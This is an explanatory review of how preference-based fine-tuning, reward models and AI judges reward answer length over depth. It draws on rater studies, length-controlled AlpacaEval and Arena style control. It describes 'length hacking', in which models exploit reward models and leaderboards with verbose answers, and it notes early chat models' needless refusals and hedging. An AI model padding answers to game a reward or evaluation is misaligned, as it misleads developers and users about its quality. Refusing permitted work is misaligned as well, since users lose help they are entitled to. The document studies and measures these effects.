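# Length and depth trade-offs in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

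## How preference-based fine-tuning works, and what length and depth mean

Preference-based fine-tuning is the stage of language model training that uses judgments about which answers are better. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use comparisons partly because people's judgments of answers are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

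There are two opposed claims about how this training affects answers. The first is that RLHF rewards concise, low-risk answers at the expense of analysis. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that when a model is more capable than the people grading it, they may mark down a correct and insightful answer because they cannot fully follow it, and may favour a wrong but convincing one for the same reason. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training data may also penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. The behaviour of early chat models gave the claim some support. *Lecture 9*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, lists hedging, uninformative answers and needless refusals among their recurring faults.

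A competing claim is that RLHF rewards length whether or not the content improves. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three sets of preference data and found that longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward on two of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "length hacking" as a common failure of RLHF, in which verbose answers earn more reward than concise correct ones.

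### From one comparison to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the full procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, the writer of a post wants advice about a first date at the beach. One model's summary has 25 words. It mentions a beach date with someone the writer met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Another model's summary has 28 words. It leaves out how the two met, but adds that this is a first date, that the writer will cycle there and that the writer is nervous, and it ends with "Thanks!" If a labeler prefers the longer summary, the training data contain the post, the two summaries and the choice, but not the reason for the choice, which may have been the extra facts, the friendly ending or simply the fuller look of the text.

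The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.5 gives 62%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. In the beach example, that means widening the gap between the 28-word summary and the 25-word one.

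Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. More seriously, very different scoring rules can fit the same choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a larger sample does not fix this, and that an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. If answers with more facts nearly always have more words, a reward model that counts words will predict nearly the same choices as one that recognises facts.

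The formula also treats each choice as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality, as *BA-DPO* (2026) observes. Raters' random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the model learns a bias that most raters share, such as one toward longer answers, as if it were quality. A single score also cannot reproduce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes these to different attributes deciding different comparisons, which could easily happen if accuracy decides one and length the next.

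The last step trains the language model itself. In this setting researchers call it the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy can drift. With π for the policy, π₀ for the model that training started from, and β for the strength of the penalty, the aim is to maximise

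average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers y that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy moves toward answers that the starting model would rarely produce. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The second effect matters because a reward model will score any string of tokens, so training without the penalty can produce nonsense that scores well.

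The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, a model might have only two possible answers to a question, a short one that it gives 80% of the time and a long one that it gives 20% of the time. If the long answer scores 0.5 higher, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to 62% of raters preferring it, its share rises to 40% with β at 0.5 and to 97% with β at 0.1. A low β can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the model, even though β has nothing to do with the raters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. As Lamparth and colleagues note, two reward models can therefore produce different policies even if they rank every pair of answers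 alike.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes the target of this training as the starting model tilted toward the answers that people prefer. These may differ from the answers people would write themselves. For example, someone may want a thorough answer from an assistant but reply to the same question from a friend in a line or two.

The score used in preference-based fine-tuning is a stand-in for what users want. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that it is at best correlated with a chatbot's real performance, and warns that optimising it too hard eventually makes the model less useful. Lambert also considers it inaccurate to blame the training method alone for early chat models' refusals, because the developers' data guidelines helped to set the balance between safety and other goals. Commercial training can combine several scores.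 OpenAI describes a mix that covers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, with relative weights that shape the model's final behaviour.

### Other methods and other sources of reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. It doesn't need a separate reward model. In theory it has the same optimum as RLHF, but it usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO scores new answers as the policy generates them.

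*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates several answers to one prompt, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The average replaces the second network that PPO normally uses to estimate the expected score.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy itself. Singhal and colleagues used a cruder version as a baseline, drawing eight answers and keeping the longest.

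An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a person. It often reads two answers side by side and picks one, while a reward model scores each answer separately. Researchers use judges to measure how often one model's answers beat another's, and developers use them to label training pairs.

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, typically in mathematics or code, rather than from preferences. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward for use with GRPO as 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns the same reward however long the response is.

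### Answer length, reasoning length and depth

Answer length is the number of words or tokens in the text intended for the user. Depth is the amount of correct and relevant analysis in that text. The two often increase together, but one can increase without the other, as in these three replies to the question "Is 91 a prime number?"

| Type of answer | Answer |
|---|---|
| Short and complete | No. 91 is 7 × 13. |
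| Long and thin | That is a great question about a fascinating area of mathematics. Prime numbers have interested people for thousands of years, and deciding whether a number is prime can take some care. Having considered 91 carefully, we can conclude that it is not a prime number. |
| Long and deep | No. 91 is 7 × 13. Below 100 it is enough to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7, because a number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. 91 looks prime because 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. |

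Both long answers are between 45 and 50 words, so word count doesn't show which is deeper. The thin one is correct but contains less information than the short one, which at least gives the factors. A deeper answer isn't always better, either. For a reader who wanted a yes or a no, the short answer is enough, and the explanation about square roots only takes more time to read.

The thin answer also complicates the contrast between the two claims about RLHF, because it shows that a low-risk answer can be long. A rater who favoured it would be rewarding both length and caution. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example of vagueness in answers about the benefits of exercise. A specific answer names the reduction of visceral fat, connects it to inflammation and diabetes risk, and explains the mechanism. The vague version says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being,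 but doesn't explain how. Comparing specific and vague answers of similar length tests more directly whether a rater or a reward model favours depth than comparing a long answer with a short one.

Reasoning length, the number of tokens a model writes while working towards its answer, is separate from answer length. Asked about 91, a model might try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 over several lines and then give the shortest answer in the table, so its reasoning would be long even though its answer was short. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists verbose answers among the failures of RLHF, and overly long reasoning traces that "look impressive but do not compute" among those of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

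### When length is a sign of quality

Longer answers often contain more information. In the summarization experiments, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers grade summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The model trained on human feedback improved on all four, most clearly on coverage, which is the share of the post's important content that the summary includes. Its summaries also became longer. For the larger of the two model sizes, differences in length explained about a third of its advantage over supervised learning alone. Not all of that third should be called bias, since some of the extra words presumably provided the extra coverage. A summary has to trade conciseness against coverage, and readers can reasonably want a little more coverage.

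A correlation between length and preference is therefore weak evidence on its own. Part of it may arise because hard questions call for longer answers than easy ones. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this effect. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reanalyses PRISM, a collection of ratings from late 2023 in which each participant scored up to four models' answers to one prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. But even among answers to the same prompt, the longer one may say more.

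Length bias is the part of a preference for longer answers that better content does not explain. Lamparth and colleagues formalize this idea by calling a feature spurious if true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are held constant. They concede that length is a difficult case because it can reflect several things at once, some relevant to quality, and preference data alone cannot fully separate them.

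Experiments avoid this difficulty by controlling the content. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) prepared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a concise correct one, a verbose correct one and an incorrect one. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose ones 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. None of the five reward models they tested did this. An older model favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones penalised them. The design controls for correctness but not for depth, since the roughly 300 extra words in the verbose answers may explain the solution or merely pad it.

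What raters see also affects how much length counts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that training tends to consider one message at a time. A clarifying question or a short reply that invites a follow-up then looks less complete than a message that covers every possibility, even if it would have been more useful in a real conversation. Schulman added that people often do like the "big info dumps" they get from models, and he was unsure how much of the style came from training choices rather than from what people want.

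The instructions given to raters also matter. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers asked labelers to choose the summary that made better use of its own length, whether that was 100 tokens or 200. Under that instruction, length had no significant effect on the judged quality of the summaries.

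## What human raters reward when they compare answers

Before rating any answers, participants in PRISM scored how important qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety were to them in an AI's answers. Length was not one of the qualities they scored, but in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an October 2026 reanalysis, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that length was more strongly linked to the ratings than any other feature they measured.

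In their sample, 1,396 crowdworkers living in 35 countries rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The typical participant held six conversations, some on a topic of their own choosing and others about their values or a controversial subject. The analysis covers only the first set of answers in each conversation. Chen, Zheng and Zhu fitted this regression:

rating = conversation effect + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

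The conversation effect absorbs whatever the answers to one prompt have in common, including the prompt's difficulty and the rater's generosity. The model effect absorbs the general popularity of the model that wrote the answer, so the weight on length is not inflated merely because better models write more. The position effect absorbs the influence of the answer's place on the screen. Each weight is therefore the difference in rating, on a scale from 1 to 100, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in the feature, among answers to the same prompt that are alike in the other eleven features.

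| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Lines with list items, headings or bold text | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, invented dialogue and repetition | +1.58 |
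| Personal fit | Similarity to the participant's self-description | +0.83 |
| Viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | +0.65 |
| Density of facts | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Positive tone | Score from a sentiment model | +0.19 |
| Validation | Phrases such as "great question" | +0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | A standard index of lexical diversity | −0.07 |
| Caution | Phrases such as "please be careful" | +0.05 |

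The standard error for length is 0.31, so chance does not plausibly explain the effect. But the effect is modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between a participant's highest and lowest ratings in one conversation. Model and position effects alone explain 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raises that to 25.6%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

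Refusal language lowered ratings and cautious phrases made almost no difference, so there is little evidence here that raters prefer low-risk answers. But counting phrases is a crude test because it doesn't distinguish necessary warnings from unnecessary ones.

Later in the conversations, participants chose between two answers from the same model. Longer answers still tended to get higher ratings, but the weight on length was only 1.84. The preference for length therefore doesn't come entirely from differences between models.

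### How far the PRISM result reaches

PRISM collected its ratings in late 2023 and capped the length of answers. The median answer had 57 words, and about 13% stopped in the middle of a sentence. When answers are this short, raters may favor the longer one because it had room to answer the question. The logarithmic scale also treats an increase from 57 words to 114 as equal to an increase from 400 to 800. PRISM provides little evidence about whether people would welcome the second increase.

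Some of the preference for longer answers seems reasonable given the question. The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those where people could choose any subject. People who write a detailed question, or ask about a dispute with several sides, have more reason to want a long answer.

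The PRISM coefficient for lists and headings is harder to generalise because formatting seldom came up in the conversations behind it. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares PRISM with MultiPref, which combines expert and non-expert votes, and with human preference data from public chatbot arenas. On its measure of how often a trait is relevant to a comparison, structured formatting scores 0.20 in PRISM, 0.47 in MultiPref and 0.71 in the arena data. Bold and italic text scores 0.02 in PRISM and 0.60 in the arena data.

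Raw averages from other datasets show smaller differences in length. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and refusals are about equally common in both. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) draws pairs from a widely used dataset of helpfulness judgments. The gap in those pairs is wider, with preferred answers averaging 142 words and rejected ones 130. These averages don't control for other differences between answers, so a real preference for length can almost disappear from them if longer answers are also more often off the point. But they do show that picking the longer answer would be a poor way to predict many human choices.

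### Longer answers look more factual

After each conversation in PRISM, participants described the opening answer they had rated highest, including how "factual and informative" it was. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared these descriptions with the answers' length and density of facts. Participants tended to find the answer more factual and informative the more it exceeded its rivals in length (standardised association 0.09), while its lead in density was almost unrelated to their judgement (0.01). When the researchers used the chosen answer's own length and density instead of its lead over the others, the associations were 0.16 for length and zero for density.

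Participants' impression of factuality followed the amount of text more closely than the concentration of checkable detail, but these associations are small and don't prove that length misled anyone. A 200-word answer with the same density of names and numbers as a 50-word answer contains four times as many of them, so a reader could be right to call it more informative. The density measure is also rough, because it counts wrong dates as well as right ones and misses any fact without a number or capital letter. Nobody checked the answers for accuracy, which would require expert ratings.

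Participants also gave reasons for choosing their favourite answer. The association between a reason and the participant's own perception of the quality it named was 0.55, compared with only 0.045 between reasons and differences in length. From a stated reason such as factuality, a developer can therefore learn what the rater perceived, but very little about whether length contributed to that perception.

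An experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives firmer evidence that length can change belief. Participants saw a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice items from many academic subjects. The part of the study that varied length had 179 participants. Each explanation came in one of three lengths and expressed low, medium or high confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", in about nine words.

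Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted short explanations more than none. They spread the styles evenly over the questions, so this was not because the model wrote more when it was right. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this by the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, a difference small enough to be noise. The models' own internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure.

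Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, and an expert might have found the flaw in a long explanation that a layperson accepted. Many preference raters are in a similar position when a question falls outside their knowledge. Unlike preference raters, the participants judged one answer at a time instead of choosing between two.

### Why people favour longer answers

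The simplest explanation for raters preferring longer answers is that they contain more of what people need. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared models' answers with and without a cue that the user likes brevity, and counted how many of the items critical to the user's decision each answer included. With the cue, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median fell from 530 words to 152, and its share of critical items from 96% to 89%. The models dropped optional items at a higher rate than critical ones, and most of the loss came from writing less. Raters may therefore have good reason to distrust very short answers.

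Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested the role of length more directly, with practising lawyers as raters. Claude Opus 4.6 had written legal documents at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The better version was nearly always longer, so the lawyers could have preferred it for its quality or its length. The researchers then kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, roughly reversing the difference in length. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version was 3,000.

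Twelve lawyers from the original study judged 300 of these altered pairs. They had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time before the change, and chose it 43.7% of the time afterwards. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q, on the assumption that the reversal changes only the sign of L:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

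This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the advantage is associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, and it may not reflect bias. If the model used the extra thousand words for useful analysis, the lawyers were right to change their minds. The researchers say their method cannot distinguish length bias from a preference for better content.

In the original comparisons, the lawyers picked the longer document 64% of the time when the two were closest in length, and 66% when the difference was greatest, at around 1,000 to 3,000 words. This fits less well with the idea that the lawyers were rewarding content. If each extra page had added value, they should have preferred the longer document more often as the difference in length grew. Yang and colleagues consider the pattern compatible with raters who respond to which document is longer and pay less attention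 to how much longer it is.

That would make length a cue that readers can see at once and use in place of a quality that takes effort to judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may fall back on superficial features, and recommends pay that does not penalise careful deliberation. De Langis and colleagues recorded what annotators read by blurring the text of 1,000 pairs of answers, so that people had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. The 300 participants each received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons averaging 300 to 350 words each.

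The annotators were more likely to skip the later parts of answers. Someone who skips the end can still see how long the answer is, so padding there may make it look thorough without boring the rater. De Langis and colleagues had already removed the longest tenth of the texts, where skipping is presumably most tempting. Their data show that people read selectively, but not that selective reading causes a preference for length. Testing that would take an experiment that varied pay or time limits and measured how much length affected people's preferences. The best support so far for the cue explanation comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer text raised people's confidence without making their judgments more accurate.

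Another possible explanation is that omissions are easier to notice than padding. When two answers are side by side, the longer one can show what the shorter one leaves out, such as a drug's side effect. To notice padding, a rater has to judge that a sentence could be cut without loss, and nothing in the other answer points to it. If so, raters should prefer length more strongly when they compare answers than when they grade each one separately, but none of the experiments above tested this. Comparison can't be the only cause, since Steyvers and colleagues found an effect of length in people who saw only one explanation per question.

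Finally, raters may undervalue brevity because they don't have to use the answer, for example by finding the one sentence that solves a problem. A long answer gives users more to read and scroll through, and often makes them wait longer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) lists reading and scrolling among the drawbacks of verbosity, and cites earlier research in which users preferred short answers for simple tasks.

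The evidence for this explanation is mixed. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, which makes them more like ordinary users than annotators who judge answers to other people's questions. They still rated longer answers higher. But they were crowdworkers in a study and may not have needed the answers. A direct test would compare people who must act on an answer with people who only grade it.

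People with a real stake in the answer can also like long answers while reading little of them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who used two chatbots to look into their own health concerns. With the longer answers, participants more often reported scanning for relevant information than reading everything. Some didn't notice the questions the chatbot asked to learn more about their case, and only one of ten answered such questions directly. In an earlier round with shorter answers, nearly everyone had answered them. Sayres and colleagues attribute the change largely to long answers that did not put the questions in a consistent place. Yet when asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. The interviews can only suggest a cause, because there were so few participants and the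 position of the questions changed along with the length, but they show that the same person can praise a long answer and miss an important part of it.

### Readers who prefer shorter answers

Raters prefer longer answers on average, but a minority want shorter ones. PRISM participants could comment on each conversation in their own words, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu searched the comments for requests about length. They found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter or more concise answers, while 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones. They also found that 12% praised brevity and 32% praised detail.

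These figures understate how many people asked. The researchers estimate that their search rules caught only about a fifth of the requests of either kind, and about a quarter of the comments flagged were false alarms. The balance between the two groups also reflects the answers people saw. These had a median length of 57 words, so participants had more reason to ask for detail than to complain about length. The same participants might divide differently over a current model's answers.

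Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. The link remained when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so it wasn't just a reaction to the answers participants had just rated. Participants' general priorities were much less useful for predicting how much weight they gave length. Those who ranked factuality highly, for instance, gave length about the same weight as everyone else. Asking users how long they want answers to be therefore seems more promising than inferring it from a wish for accuracy or helpfulness.

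After adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that the average weight on length is 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If the weights follow a bell curve, as their statistical model assumes, roughly 9% of participants would rate a shorter answer higher when the other features are equal. A reward model that learns one set of weights from everyone's choices would serve this group badly.

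Identifying its members is difficult. The researchers estimated each person's weight on length twice, from two random halves of that person's conversations, and the two estimates were almost uncorrelated. Six conversations are too few to separate a stable preference from the demands of particular questions. Adding what people had said about length and formatting in their other conversations improved predictions of their choices by only 0.13 percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 65.8%.

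A preference for long answers matters more if those answers don't help people more, and data from a university course in artificial intelligence suggest they may not. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, studied 1,718 moments at which a student was still confused after a chatbot's explanation. They looked at the chatbot's next reply, which averaged 442 words, and at what the student wrote afterwards. Each additional 100 words in the reply was associated with 20% lower odds that the student showed signs of understanding and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of the replies in the shortest quarter and 6.1% of those in the longest.

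When a reply included an analogy, a comparison or an example, the odds of understanding were about twice as high as for a reply of the same length without one. Only 5% of replies included any of these. Students may have needed a more concrete explanation more than a longer one.

All these tutoring results are correlational. A difficult problem can lead the chatbot to write a long reply and also leave the student confused, which would produce the same pattern even if the length did no harm. Sharmin and colleagues also counted students as having understood if they moved on to a new topic without further signs of confusion, but some of those students may have given up.

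## AI judges and leaderboards: comparing answers with length held constant

Developers use AI judges both to label training pairs and to measure the results of training. If a judge prefers long answers, the model can learn that preference from the labels, and the evaluation may then count the extra length as progress. For example, *RainbowPO* (2024) combines several refinements of preference training and evaluates them with AlpacaEval, in which a language model chooses between answers.

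### How far AI judges share the human preference for length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared how GPT-4 and people judge answers of different lengths. GPT-4 wrote a normal, a concise and a detailed answer to each of 805 everyday instructions, then judged the concise and detailed answers against the normal ones. It preferred the concise answer in 16.0% of cases and the detailed one in 65.8%. For 25 people with expertise in language models, the figures were 10.8% and 61.6%. GPT-4 therefore favored longer answers about as strongly as the people did.

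A judge may also favour length over correctness. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites a 2024 experiment by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers even when they were wrong and the short alternative was right.

Hu and colleagues argue that length matters to a judge mainly because longer answers contain more information. They treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers traits such as correctness and consistency, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it by conditional entropy, which is roughly the information in the answer that the question does not already determine.

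To test this, they pasted GPT-4's normal answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, so its judgments did not depend on length alone. They then had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges and compared these with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average words | Information mass | Share preferred to the normal answer |
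|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.51 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.58 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.60 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.62 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.63 | 67.0% |

The judge's preference for length had a limit, since the 913-word answers did worse than the 708-word ones. But information mass rose with word count throughout, so these comparisons can't show which of the two the judge responded to. Entropy also doesn't measure whether information is true or useful, so a judge that rewards it isn't necessarily rewarding depth.

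### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by their answers to the same 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the new model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval did not control for length at first because people, like the judge, favored longer answers. Once it became a public leaderboard, models could exploit this bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people, according to Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

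Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the two models' answers had been equally long. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns the sum z into a probability, just as the Bradley-Terry model does with a difference in scores. The model term represents the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

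φ × tanh((model's length − baseline's length) / s)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and φ is the weight that the regression gives to length. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, a difference of two counts as 0.96, and no difference can count for more than 1.

The next step is to set the length term to zero, its value when both answers are equally long. The remaining terms give a new probability for each instruction, and the average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

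To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half of the instructions and 200 words longer on the other half. The standard deviation of the differences is then 100 words, so the longer answers exceed the baseline's length by two standard deviations. Suppose also that the instructions are equally hard, so the instruction term is zero, and that the regression estimates the model term as −0.2 and φ as 0.8.

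| Model's answers (invented) | Model term | Length term | Sum | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as the baseline's | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 200 words longer | −0.2 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 64% |

The model appears to beat the baseline, with a raw win rate of about 54%, but its win rate is only 45% on every instruction when the length term is set to zero.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows each win rate before and after length control.

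| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the concise and detailed versions shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's gap fell only from 15 points to 12. Some length bias may have survived the correction, or Claude's detailed answers may have been better.

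The correction also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, up 20 places on the leaderboard. A version of the open model Mistral trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say such changes fit the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's bias.

### Style control and the Llama 4 Maverick dispute

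Human votes need a similar correction. Chatbot Arena, a public website that later became LMArena and now goes by the name Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks them to vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry regression turns the votes into a score for each model. In August 2024 the group that ran the site added style to that regression, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

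P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + Σ (weight × style difference))

The style features are the numbers of tokens, headings, lists and bold passages. Each is measured as the difference between the two answers divided by their total, (A − B) / (A + B), and then normalised. Before normalisation, 20 extra tokens count as 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but as only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

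In the LMSYS regression, length had a weight of 0.249, while no formatting feature had a weight above 0.031. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one normalised unit has a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them.

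With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Formatting affected Claude 3 Opus's rank more than length did. Controlling for length alone raised it only to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone raised it to 8th.

These results complicate one of the arguments for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues report that length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A real improvement would be a little surprising, because Arena voters also favour long answers. Perhaps developers had tuned some models so closely to AlpacaEval's judge that their answers were longer than human voters would reward. Either way, agreement with Arena votes can't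 show that the corrected score measures depth, because those votes favour length.

Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, shows how much tuning for votes can achieve. It ranked second on LMArena, but the entry was an "experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta's label did not make clear that the results differed from those of the freely available model. The rules did not forbid customised entries, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and changed its policies.

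The released version of Maverick came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later told Patel in an interview that tuning a version for the top of the leaderboard had been "relatively easy". Willison also quotes the interview.

Style control removed only part of the experimental version's advantage. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that it fell from second place to fifth, still far above the released version. The two versions' placings may not be strictly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests the tuning also improved something the style features did not measure. That could have been the substance of the answers or another surface trait, such as tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extended control that includes emojis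 and sentiment.

### Whether length control removes credit for depth

If deeper answers are longer because analysis takes space, correcting for length may penalise depth. In the invented example, the model won more often when it wrote 200 extra words, but the regression would give the same 45% whether those words were padding or a step the proof needed. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. It proposes randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

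The regression can also make the opposite mistake, attributing losses to brevity when they have another cause. Dubois and colleagues tried to cheat their own method by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted many more wins at equal length, so the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

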